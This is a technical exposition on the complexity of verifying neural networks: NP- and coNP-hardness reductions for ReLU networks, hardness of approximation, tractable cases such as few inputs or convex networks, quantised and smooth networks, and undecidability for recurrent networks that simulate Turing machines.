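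The alarm network from the first section, $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$, needs three bits, one for each ReLU. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$ around the point (3, 2), the bits "active, active, inactive" reduce the output to $x_1$. The linear program then has the constraints $2.4 \le x_1 \le 3.6$, $1.4 \le x_2 \le 2.6$, $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 \le 2.5$, and the point (2.4, 2) satisfies them all. The bits "active, active, active" require both $x_2 \ge 0$ and $-x_2 \ge 0$, so $x_2 = 0$. No point in the box has $x_2 = 0$, so that linear program has no solution.

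*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first published proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but did not show that a counterexample can be written with few enough digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an extended version of a paper by Sälzer and Lange, proves directly that short counterexamples exist. It also covers every other activation function made of linear pieces, for which the certificate has to name a piece for each unit.

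Wurm points out that all of this is the simplest case of a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem places each statement built from linear inequalities, "exists" and "for every" at the level of the polynomial hierarchy that matches the number of alternations between "exists" and "for every". It applies to a network as long as the unknowns are inputs, which the network multiplies by fixed weights. If the weights are unknown too, the constraints contain products of two unknowns, so they are no longer linear and the argument fails.

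### Four units per clause

For the other half of the proof, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction short enough to check by hand. The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable of the formula, with 1 meaning "true". A literal is a variable or its negation, and its value $\ell$ is $x_i$ for the variable and $1 - x_i$ for the negation.

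Each clause gets four ReLU units. Three of them, one per literal, compute $\text{ReLU}(\ell - \tfrac12)$, and the output layer multiplies each result by $\tfrac23$. The fourth, the overflow unit, takes the average $L_C$ of the clause's three literal values and computes $\text{ReLU}(L_C - \tfrac13)$, which the output layer subtracts. The whole network is

$$g(x) = \sum_{C}\Big[\tfrac23\big(\text{ReLU}(\ell_1 - \tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(\ell_2 - \tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(\ell_3 - \tfrac12)\big) - \text{ReLU}(L_C - \tfrac13)\Big],$$

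where the sum runs over all clauses $C$ and $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$ are the literal values of $C$. For the single clause $(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$, it gives the following values.

| Input | Literal units, weighted | Overflow unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

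Every true literal adds 1/3, and the overflow unit takes away whatever the second and third true literals have added. A satisfied clause therefore contributes exactly 1/3, however many of its literals are true, and a false clause contributes nothing. With $m$ clauses, of which an assignment leaves $u$ unsatisfied, the output is $(m - u)/3$. Soltanalian proves that no other point of the cube does better than the best assignment:

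$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} g(x) = \frac{m - u^*}{3},$$

where $u^*$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

The claim "the output never exceeds $(m-1)/3$ on the cube" is therefore true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking it is also a robustness query, because the cube is the box with $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ around the point (½, …, ½). At that point, every clause contributes −1/6, so the output is well below the threshold. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 1,600 units in one hidden layer, and each unit reads at most three inputs. Wurm's reduction needs fewer units but two hidden layers.

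### Why fractional inputs never help

An input of ½ makes a variable half true and its negation half true as well. It might therefore earn partial credit from clauses that contradict each other, which no assignment can do. To see why this never pays, let $\delta_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The weighted output of a literal unit is then

$$\tfrac23\,\text{ReLU}(\ell - \tfrac12) = \tfrac13(\ell - \delta_i).$$

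If $\ell$ is at most ½, then $\delta_i = \ell$ and both sides are zero. Otherwise $\delta_i = 1 - \ell$ and both sides equal $(2\ell - 1)/3$. Adding the three literal units of a clause and subtracting its overflow unit gives the contribution

$$\min\big(L_C, \tfrac13\big) - \tfrac13 D_C,$$

where $D_C$ is the sum of the three distances. The first term caps the credit for the clause at 1/3, and the second is a charge for every input that is not 0 or 1.

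Rounding every input to 0 or 1, with ½ going up to 1, never lowers the contribution of any clause, and so never lowers the sum. If the rounded assignment satisfies a clause, that clause contributes 1/3 after rounding, and it can't have contributed more before. If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, none of its literal values was above ½ before rounding, so each was equal to its distance $\delta_i$. The average $L_C$ was then exactly $D_C/3$, so the charge cancelled any credit and the clause contributed at most zero. After rounding, it contributes exactly zero.

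A formula on three variables shows the effect. It has eight clauses, one for each way of negating some, all or none of the variables. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the maximum output is 7/3. At (½, ½, ½), where every literal is half true, the output is −4/3.

Soltanalian also tested the identity numerically on 18 random formulas with up to 47 clauses. A general-purpose solver maximised each network over the cube, and the maxima matched the identity up to rounding error.

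### What the network shares with a tree ensemble

Both reductions rely on addition. Each small tree or small group of ReLU units is trivial to check alone, and the difficulty arises only when the model adds up their results. A model that can add up many small local tests is therefore hard to verify in general.

A tree's threshold tests round fractional inputs, but a ReLU unit, once active, responds to every change in its input. The network therefore needs extra units, or a well-chosen combination of weights, to ensure that fractional inputs offer no advantage. The first published proof failed at this step.

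### From several outputs to one

Katz and colleagues wrote *Reluplex* mainly to introduce a verifier. They used it to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. The complexity proof is in an appendix. For each clause, their network computes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3)\big),$$

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise, and the query asks whether the sum over all clauses can reach $m$. This works for inputs that are 0 or 1. To exclude all others, Katz and colleagues added an output for each variable that computes $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ for a very small $\epsilon$, and required it to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. They stated that only inputs within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1 meet this condition.

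Sälzer and Lange noticed that every input between 0 and 1 in fact meets this condition. At $x = 2\epsilon$, for example, the extra output is zero, which is in the permitted range. The formula with all eight clauses is unsatisfiable, but at (½, ½, ½) the literal values of each clause add up to 3/2, so each clause counts as satisfied and the sum is 8. The reduction would wrongly classify the formula as satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange instead compute $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which takes two ReLU units, and require it to be zero, which is true only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the same error slightly differently in a 2021 version of their paper.

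Even after the repair, the proof assumed a rather elaborate query. The network has one output per variable in addition to the sum, and all of these outputs have to meet their conditions at the same input. Sälzer and Lange went on to remove this assumption with a network that has one hidden layer and a single output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_i - \tfrac12\big| \;-\; \sum_{C} \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3)\big).$$

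On the unit cube, the first sum reaches its maximum of $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, the second sum equals the number of false clauses. The output can therefore reach $n/2$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network needs only $2n + m$ units, or 600 for the formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses.

Soltanalian's network is larger, but its maximum gives more information. The maximum of Sälzer and Lange's network doesn't show how many clauses have to fail, because when the formula is unsatisfiable, fractional inputs can give a higher output than every assignment, although they never reach $n/2$. For example, if the eight-clause formula lists every clause twice, each assignment gives $\tfrac32 - 2 = -\tfrac12$, while (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

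These networks use special weights, such as ½ and −1, which training is unlikely to produce in the right places. Sälzer and Lange address this by proving hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, $-c$, 0 and $d$, where $c$ and $d$ can be any positive fractions. The three-value networks need more layers and again several outputs. All the networks in the 2021 paper may also contain units that pass on their weighted sum unchanged, whereas networks in practice often apply ReLU to every hidden unit. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* proves hardness for networks with only ReLU units.

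Another of their theorems shows that verification stays NP-hard even when each ReLU unit has a single input. The difficulty comes from having several conditions on the output. Each clause has its own output, which adds up the values of the clause's literals and must be at least 1, and these conditions link features that no ReLU unit combines. By contrast, a sum of stumps, which also use one feature each, is easy to check over a box.

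### Any set of inputs

The networks so far are hard to check on the whole unit cube, which leaves open whether a smaller or differently shaped input set would help. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it does not. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights and ask whether one can divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. Their network has one input per vertex, two ReLU units per edge and no biases:

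$$f(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \text{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\big) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

If the vertices of one group get the input 1 and the others 0, the output is the total weight between the groups. For any other input, the output is a sum of the totals for different divisions, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Take a triangle with weight 3 between vertices 1 and 2, and weight −2 on each of the other two edges. Separating vertex 1 from the rest gives $3 - 2 = 1$, and separating vertex 3 gives −4. At the input (1, 0.4, 0), a cut-off between 0.4 and 1 separates vertex 1, and a cut-off between 0 and 0.4 separates vertex 3. These ranges have lengths 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot (-4) = -1$. Because the multipliers are never negative, some input gives a positive output exactly when some division has a positive total.

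Without biases, halving the inputs halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Biases can move the origin to any other point and change the threshold from zero to any other number. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for every threshold and every input set that contains a ball, however small. In particular, choosing a tiny $\varepsilon$ doesn't make robustness easy to check in the worst case.

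Sälzer and Lange had already settled the case of one hidden layer and one output for inputs in the unit cube, although Froese and colleagues describe the case as open until their paper. Their 2024 proof removed the restriction to the cube. Froese and colleagues also acknowledge that a 2021 result by Kulmburg and Althoff implies the hardness of their problem. That result shows that checking whether one zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments, lies inside another is coNP-hard. The positive and negative terms of the network each correspond to a zonotope, and the output is positive somewhere exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second.

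### Approximation is hard too

A verifier doesn't always need the exact maximum. If the output must stay below 100 and the true maximum is 20, an upper bound of 60 is good enough. A fast method guaranteed to come within a factor of three of the true maximum would therefore be enough in this case.

Soltanalian's network already shows that approximating the maximum very accurately is NP-hard. By a theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses. With 400 clauses, the network's maximum is about 133 in the first case and at most slightly over 117 in the second. A polynomial-time method that always came within 10% of the maximum could distinguish the two cases, which would prove that P = NP. Allowing a fixed absolute error doesn't make the problem easier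 either, because the difference between the two cases grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian's hardness result survives random noise in the weights for the same reason.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The network built from a graph outputs zero at the origin, so its maximum over a box around the origin is either zero or positive. An estimate within a given factor of the maximum, even a factor of a million, must be zero in the first case and positive in the second. Checking whether the estimate is positive would therefore answer the question about the graph.

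The distance to the nearest counterexample is also hard to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows this for the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can always return a radius that contains no counterexample and is within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true distance, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.

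If P ≠ NP, then no fast incomplete verifier, such as interval arithmetic, can therefore guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. Such verifiers can still be precise enough for a particular query, as interval arithmetic was for the alarm network with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

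## Which restrictions on ReLU networks make checking easier

The networks in the hardness proofs have one input for every variable of the formula, exact fractions as weights, and both positive and negative weights after the hidden layer. Many practical networks lack some of these features. A controller may have only a few inputs, and hardware rounds the weights. If one of these features caused the difficulty, a verifier could be fast on every network without that feature.

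### Few inputs

A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs these points form a line, with three a plane, and in general a hyperplane. The hyperplanes of $n$ units divide a space with $d$ dimensions into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}$$

regions, and each region has a single activation pattern. For 300 units and two inputs, this is $1 + 300 + 44{,}850 = 45{,}151$ regions, so almost all of the $2^{300}$ conceivable patterns never occur. A verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program in each.

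Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this to show that a network with one hidden layer can be checked in polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. The number of steps grows roughly as $n^{d+2}$, and each step solves a linear program. They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of each of several groups of linear functions and output the largest minimum. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but doing so may require exponentially many linear functions.

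In a deeper network, the second layer divides each of these regions again, because the weighted sums of its units are linear within a region. The numbers of regions multiply from layer to layer. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists all the regions of a network with $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of up to $n$ units in about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ time. The bound on the number of regions depends heavily on how the units are arranged:

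| Arrangement of 300 units | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 300 | 45,151 | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | $8 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Six hidden layers of 50 | $4 \times 10^{18}$ | $2 \times 10^{38}$ | $2 \times 10^{84}$ |

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Listing $2 \times 10^{38}$ regions is infeasible, so even five inputs are too many for this method if the network is deep.

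Froese and colleagues show that finding a counterexample is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs $d$, even for networks with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as finding a clique of $k$ vertices in a graph, with $k$ as the parameter. Verification is therefore unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in $d$, which would require an algorithm that keeps $d$ out of the exponent of $n$.

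The proof starts from the problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each colour in a graph whose vertices have $k$ colours. The network has one input per colour, however large the graph is. Each vertex has its own whole number, and setting an input to that number selects the vertex. Three ReLU units per vertex produce a spike of height 1 at its number. Three more units per edge produce a spike where the two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers at the edge's ends. The numbers come from a set in which all sums of two numbers differ, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, so a sum of 9 can only come from vertices 1 and 8. For three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains the clique (three vertices and three edges) and never exceeds 5 if it doesn't.

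Each further hidden layer moves the problem up one level in the W-hierarchy, a series of classes that theorists believe to be increasingly hard. Froese and colleagues also derived a more precise bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent in any algorithm's running time would have to grow in proportion to $d$, so listing the regions would be essentially optimal. The September 2026 version of their paper relies on the hypothesis, but OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it the following month, so this bound is no longer supported. The W[1]-hardness results remain, and they matter as long as W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The hypothesis implied that they are not, but this may well be true anyway.

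A small number of inputs helps more with some questions than with others. Froese and colleagues (2024) study whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. This question is coNP-complete too, but they answer it in time $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Their algorithm searches for a region in which the active units don't determine the input. It activates units one at a time, considering at most $d+1$ candidates at each step. For five inputs, that makes at most $6^5 = 7{,}776$ combinations, regardless of the number of units in the layer. With two hidden layers, injectivity is also W[1]-hard.

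### Narrow networks

A network with one input and $L$ layers of four units has at most $5^L$ regions, because four units can divide a line into at most five intervals. This bound is still exponential in the depth. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for these networks with an input between 0 and 1, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete.

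The reduction from 3-SAT encodes a whole assignment as one number. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for "true" and 3 for "false", so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, which is 29/64 in ordinary notation. The layers extract the digits one at a time and track whether the current clause is satisfied.

The choice of digits matters because the output of a ReLU network is continuous. In binary, the numbers that start with 0 and those that start with 1 meet at ½, so the output can't be 0 on one side and 1 on the other. In base 4, numbers with the first digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those with the first digit 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so the output can change gradually between ½ and ¾.

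Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode an assignment and must not count as counterexamples. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a block of two units per layer and repeat it $n$ times. The resulting output is zero only very close to the $2^n$ valid encodings. Carrying this error signal through all the later layers takes the fourth unit. If the query allows only valid encodings as inputs, three units per layer are enough for NP-completeness.

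Checking is easy when a network has one unit per layer. The output of such a network either never falls or never rises as the input increases, so its largest and smallest values on an interval are at the two ends, and a verifier only has to run the network twice. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, the complexity of checking networks with two or three units per layer is an open question.

### Noisy weights

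Soltanalian shows that adding random noise to a network's weights doesn't make exact verification easy, even at a fixed noise level. The original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and each receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005). If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time at this noise level for every original network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error.

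The proof is difficult because the effects of noise on many weights add up. In the network with four units per clause, if the best assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied, the network's maximum is only ⅓ lower than it is for a satisfiable formula. In a large network, noise can easily hide this difference. Soltanalian therefore uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard.

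With 400 clauses, the maximum is 133.3 for the first kind and at most 120 for the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of 6.7 on each side. By Soltanalian's estimates, the noise shifts the output by no more than about 3.6 on average, and the probability that it changes the verdict is below $e^{-50}$. Both the margin and the shift grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the same noise level works for formulas of any size.

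With twice as much noise, the estimated shift would exceed the margin and the theorem's proof would fail, so whether heavier noise makes verification easy remains open. But heavier noise also changes the model more, so we can infer little about the original network from a proof about the noisy one.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they calculate with numbers only a few bits long, often eight. This makes the set of inputs finite, but 100 eight-bit inputs still have $2^{800}$ possible combinations. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that finding a counterexample remains NP-complete if the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear. The reduction from 3-SAT needs only the weights 0, ±½ and ±1, which even low-precision number formats can represent exactly.

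Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which suggested that low precision makes verification considerably harder. Alsmann and colleagues argue that many readers misunderstood this result. In their view, the extra difficulty arises only when the output conditions refer to individual bits and the query states the bit-width as a number, so it doesn't come from quantisation itself.

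Henzinger and colleagues start from logical formulas that alternate between "exists" and "for every". If "for every" applies to $k$ variables, there are $2^k$ cases to check. The proof stores them in one number with $2^k$ bits, one bit per case, and the output condition evaluates the formula on all the bits at once. The query stays short because writing the bit-width takes only about $k$ binary digits. For $k = 50$, each number in the network would have about $10^{15}$ bits.

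No hardware works with such numbers. If the weights are already stored at the stated precision, the size of the network grows with the bit-width. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem then stays NP-complete even with conditions on individual bits. If the bit-width is given as a separate number, the problem with such conditions is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic and for floating-point arithmetic with a fixed number of exponent bits. For general floating-point arithmetic, the exact complexity is open, but it lies between PSPACE and NEXP.

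Henzinger and colleagues point out that a condition that holds for a network in exact arithmetic can fail once the network is quantised. A verifier that ignores rounding may therefore be unsound and classify an unsafe network as safe.

### Smooth activation functions

Exact verification is harder for networks that use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, which have no sharp switch between active and inactive. These functions involve exponentials, and whether any algorithm can decide exact statements about them depends on unproved hypotheses, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks*.

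One version of the problem adds a tolerance $\delta$. The verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within $\delta$ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. Either answer is acceptable for cases in between. This version is NP-complete for networks with six units per layer and any of the common smooth activation functions, because smooth units can approximate ReLU units closely and the tolerance allows for the remaining error. Verifying smooth networks is therefore still hard, and the tolerance only reduces the difficulty to that of verifying ReLU networks.

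Exact answers are possible if each unit outputs a fixed power of its weighted sum. The decision boundary is then the set of zeros of a polynomial. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, calculate the straight-line distance from a test point to this boundary. At the nearest boundary point, the line from the test point meets the boundary at a right angle, which gives a system of polynomial equations. They compute all the solutions, including complex ones, and keep the nearest real one. Their measure of difficulty is the number of solutions, which for a typical boundary of degree $D$ with $d$ inputs is

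$$D\,\big(1 + (D-1) + (D-1)^2 + \dots + (D-1)^{d-1}\big).$$

For 20 inputs, this is about 3.1 million at degree 3 but only 40 at degree 2. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units has a boundary of degree 2, so its robustness is easy to check under straight-line distance. Such networks are hard to verify over a box, however, for a reason that also applies to convex networks.

### Convex networks

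In a convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, as *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) explains. Inputs may also feed directly into later layers, and these weights may have either sign. The output is then a convex function of the input, so between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining their outputs. This is because the first layer's weighted sums are linear, and therefore convex. Taking the larger of zero and a convex function gives a convex function, and so does adding convex functions with non-negative weights.

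Restricting a ReLU network to be convex in its input makes it easy to check that the output never falls below a threshold. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) gives a linear program that finds the smallest output. It replaces each equation $y = \max(0, s)$ with the two constraints $y \ge s$ and $y \ge 0$, which allow $y to be larger than the value the network computes. In a general network, this could produce a minimum that the network never reaches, but in a convex network a larger $y$ can never lower the final output, so the program's minimum is the true minimum. Solving the program requires no guess about which units are active and takes time polynomial in the numbers of inputs, units and layers.

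For example, the alarm network from the first section can be written as the convex network $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, since $\text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2) = x_2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.4$ around (3, 2), the program minimises $y + x_2$ subject to $y \ge x_1 - x_2$, $y \ge 0$ and the limits of the box. The first constraint gives $y + x_2 \ge x_1 \ge 2.6$, and the program reaches this value. This proves that the alarm stays on, whereas interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of 1.8 and the answer "unknown".

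Checking that the output never *exceeds* a threshold is hard. The graph network from the previous section is convex if every edge has weight 1, the case that Soltanalian describes:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} |x_i - x_j|.$$

If all inputs but one are fixed, $g$ is a convex function of the remaining input, so it is largest when that input is 0 or 1. Applying this to each input in turn shows that $g$ reaches its maximum over the unit cube at a point with only zeros and ones. At such a point, $g$ is the number of edges between the vertices set to 0 and those set to 1, so its maximum is the size of the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute. For a triangle the maximum is 2, because every division into two groups leaves at least one edge inside a group. The minimum of $g$ is trivially zero, reached when all inputs are equal. Maximizing the output of a network with squaring units over a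 box is also NP-hard, since $\sum (x_i - x_j)^2$ has the same maximum over the cube.

Convexity still helps with upper bounds if there are few inputs. A convex function on a box with $d$ inputs is largest at one of the $2^d$ corners, so a verifier can run the network at each of them. For 20 inputs, this takes about a million runs, however many units and layers the network has. If the query limits the total change to the inputs ($L_1$) instead of the change to each one, the allowed region has only $2d$ corners, so 40 runs are enough. Sums of stumps show the opposite pattern, since they are easy to check over a box and hard to check under a limit on the total change.

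Upper bounds on the output are easy to check for the two-level lattice networks of Ferlez and Shoukry. The output exceeds a threshold exactly when all the linear functions in at least one group exceed it, and one linear program per group can check this for any input dimension. Lower bounds are hard to check because these networks can encode 3-SAT formulas, with one group per clause. For example, $(a \lor b \lor \lnot c)$ becomes $\min(1-a,\ 1-b,\ c)$. The output is the largest of these minima, so it is below ½ exactly when every clause has a literal whose term is below ½. Rounding the inputs then gives a satisfying assignment. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes every minimum zero. The output therefore stays at or above ½ on the whole unit cube exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

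| Network with one output, over a box | Output never below the threshold | Output never above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | one linear program | coNP-complete |
| Two-level lattice | coNP-complete | one linear program per group |
| General ReLU | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Whether a class of networks is easy to check therefore depends on the property. For a convex alarm network, it is easy to prove that an alarm will persist under small changes to the input, but hard to prove that the network will stay silent. A designer who cares more about silence can instead train a convex network to output a safety margin, and sound the alarm when the margin falls too low. Proving silence then requires a lower bound on the margin, which a linear program can check.

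This works only when a single output is compared with a fixed threshold. When a classifier has two convex outputs, its decision depends on their difference, which may not be convex. The graph network with positive and negative edge weights from the previous section computes such a difference, so these classifiers are coNP-hard to check even on very small boxes.

It can be hard to check whether a trained network is convex. Froese and colleagues describe a polynomial-time test for networks with one hidden layer, whatever the signs of their weights. With two hidden layers, testing for convexity is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. A more reliable way to get a convex network is therefore to restrict the signs of its weights during training.

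## Recurrent networks and transformers

The networks in the previous sections take a fixed number of inputs and compute their output in a single pass. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, and a language model reads text of any length. A query about such a model must also specify how many steps the model may take or how long its input may be. This number plays the role of running time, and the difficulty of verification depends on whether the query limits it.

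### A tape in two numbers

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues study a ReLU network $N$ with four inputs and four outputs, all between 0 and 1, and at most four units per layer. They apply it repeatedly from a starting point $x_0$, so that $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$, and prove that such networks can simulate every Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. It has a finite table of rules, an unlimited tape of symbols, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Because the tape is unlimited, the four numbers have to hold a tape of any length.

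The encoding is the one from the narrow-network reduction, which writes numbers in base 4 and uses only the digits 1 and 3. The first coordinate holds the tape to the left of the head. The second holds the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape. The third is scratch space. To read the first digit of a stored number $x$, the network computes

$$\text{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - 8\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34),$$

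which equals 1 or 3 whenever the first digit is 1 or 3. Computing $4x - \text{lead}(x)$ then removes that digit. If $x$ is 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64, the first digit is 1 and $4x - 1 = 13/16$, which is 0.31 in base 4. Conversely, $(x + a)/4$ puts the digit $a$ in front of $x$. When the head moves, the network takes a digit off one side of the tape and puts it on the other.

This arithmetic has to be exact because removing a digit multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 4. After ten steps, an error of one millionth grows to about 1.

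### Flagging invalid starting points

As in the narrow-network reduction, most points in the query box are not valid encodings. From these points, the simulation could reach the unsafe region for reasons unrelated to the machine. The network can't convert them into valid encodings first. Its output varies continuously and there are gaps between valid encodings, so any such conversion would map the entire box to a single encoding.

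The fourth coordinate solves this problem by recording violations. Before each step, the network computes an error that is zero exactly when the state and the digits next to the head are valid. The fourth coordinate then becomes the larger of its old value and this error, so it never falls. If the first coordinate starts at 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, its digits never cause an error. If it starts at 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4, its first digit, 0, gives an error of ½, and the fourth coordinate stays at ½ or above from then on. This starting point can't produce a false counterexample, because a point is unsafe under the query only if its fourth coordinate is zero. An invalid digit that the head never reaches doesn't affect the computation.

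### Limits on the number of steps

The query asks whether some starting point in the box leads to the unsafe region within $T$ steps. Its complexity depends on how the query writes $T$:

| Limit on the number of steps | Finding a counterexample |
|---|---|
| In unary (as $T$ strokes) | NP-complete |
| In binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

The notation changes the length of the query. A limit of a million steps takes a million symbols in unary but only 20 in binary. In unary, the query is as long as the computation being checked, so a verifier can treat the iterated network as one deep feedforward network. In binary, running the network for $T$ steps can take exponential time. The verifier also has to find the right starting point, which can encode an exponentially long tape. If the query fixed the tape's contents, the problem would be complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems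 that algorithms can solve in exponential time without guessing.

Without a limit, the query can express the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. The query is then undecidable even if the box contains only one starting point. By checking one step, then two, and so on, a verifier can eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but it may never stop if there is none. Bournez and colleagues show that even approximating the worst output to within an error below ¼ is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable in the same three cases.

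### Neural controllers in a loop

A neural controller chooses an action, the system responds, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. If a ReLU network models the system's response, the controller and the system form a block $N$, and the states reachable in $k$ steps are the outputs of $k$ copies of $N$ in sequence. Verifying safety over a fixed horizon therefore means verifying a large feedforward network. If a controller with 300 units, like the collision-avoidance networks from *Reluplex*, decided once per second, an hour of operation would correspond to a network with more than a million units, not counting the units that model the aircraft.

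A designer can prove a loop safe for any number of steps by finding a region that contains every starting point, contains no unsafe point, and cannot be left in one step. Checking the last condition is an ordinary feedforward query. However, some safe loops have no such region that finitely many linear inequalities can describe. If every safe loop had one, a verifier could search for regions and counterexamples at the same time and would always find one or the other, so the problem would be decidable, which it is not.

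Real controllers may also be easier to verify than the simulated Turing machines, which depend on magnifying small differences by a factor of 4. If each step of a loop halves the distance between any two states, states that start one unit apart are less than a thousandth of a unit apart after ten steps. Bournez and colleagues believe that preventing a network from increasing distances would bring the complexity below NEXP and undecidability, but they leave this open.

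### Reading one symbol at a time

Some recurrent networks also receive a new symbol at every step, as when a spam filter reads an email word by word. Bollig proves that it is undecidable whether such a network accepts any text at all, if its hidden units are ReLUs and its output is a sigmoid. The proof uses probabilistic automata rather than a tape. These automata move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol they read. The network's hidden units store the probability of each state and update it after each symbol. It is known to be undecidable whether some text makes the probability of ending in an accepting state exceed a given threshold.

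Both undecidability proofs need numbers with unlimited precision. For example, if the probabilities are multiples of one third, their denominators can reach 3.5 billion after 20 symbols. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with $D$ hidden values of $k$ bits each has at most $2^{kD}$ states. The problem is therefore decidable on real hardware, because a verifier could explore every reachable state and stop. But this is impractical even for a network with four 64-bit values, which may have $2^{256}$ states.

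### Transformers and tilings

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process all positions of a text together. Each position holds a vector that represents one token (a word or part of a word). In an attention layer, every position assigns scores to the other positions and receives a weighted average of their vectors. Deployed models use softmax attention, which gives every visible position some weight. Theorists often study hard attention, in which only the positions with the highest score receive weight. A positional embedding encodes each token's position.

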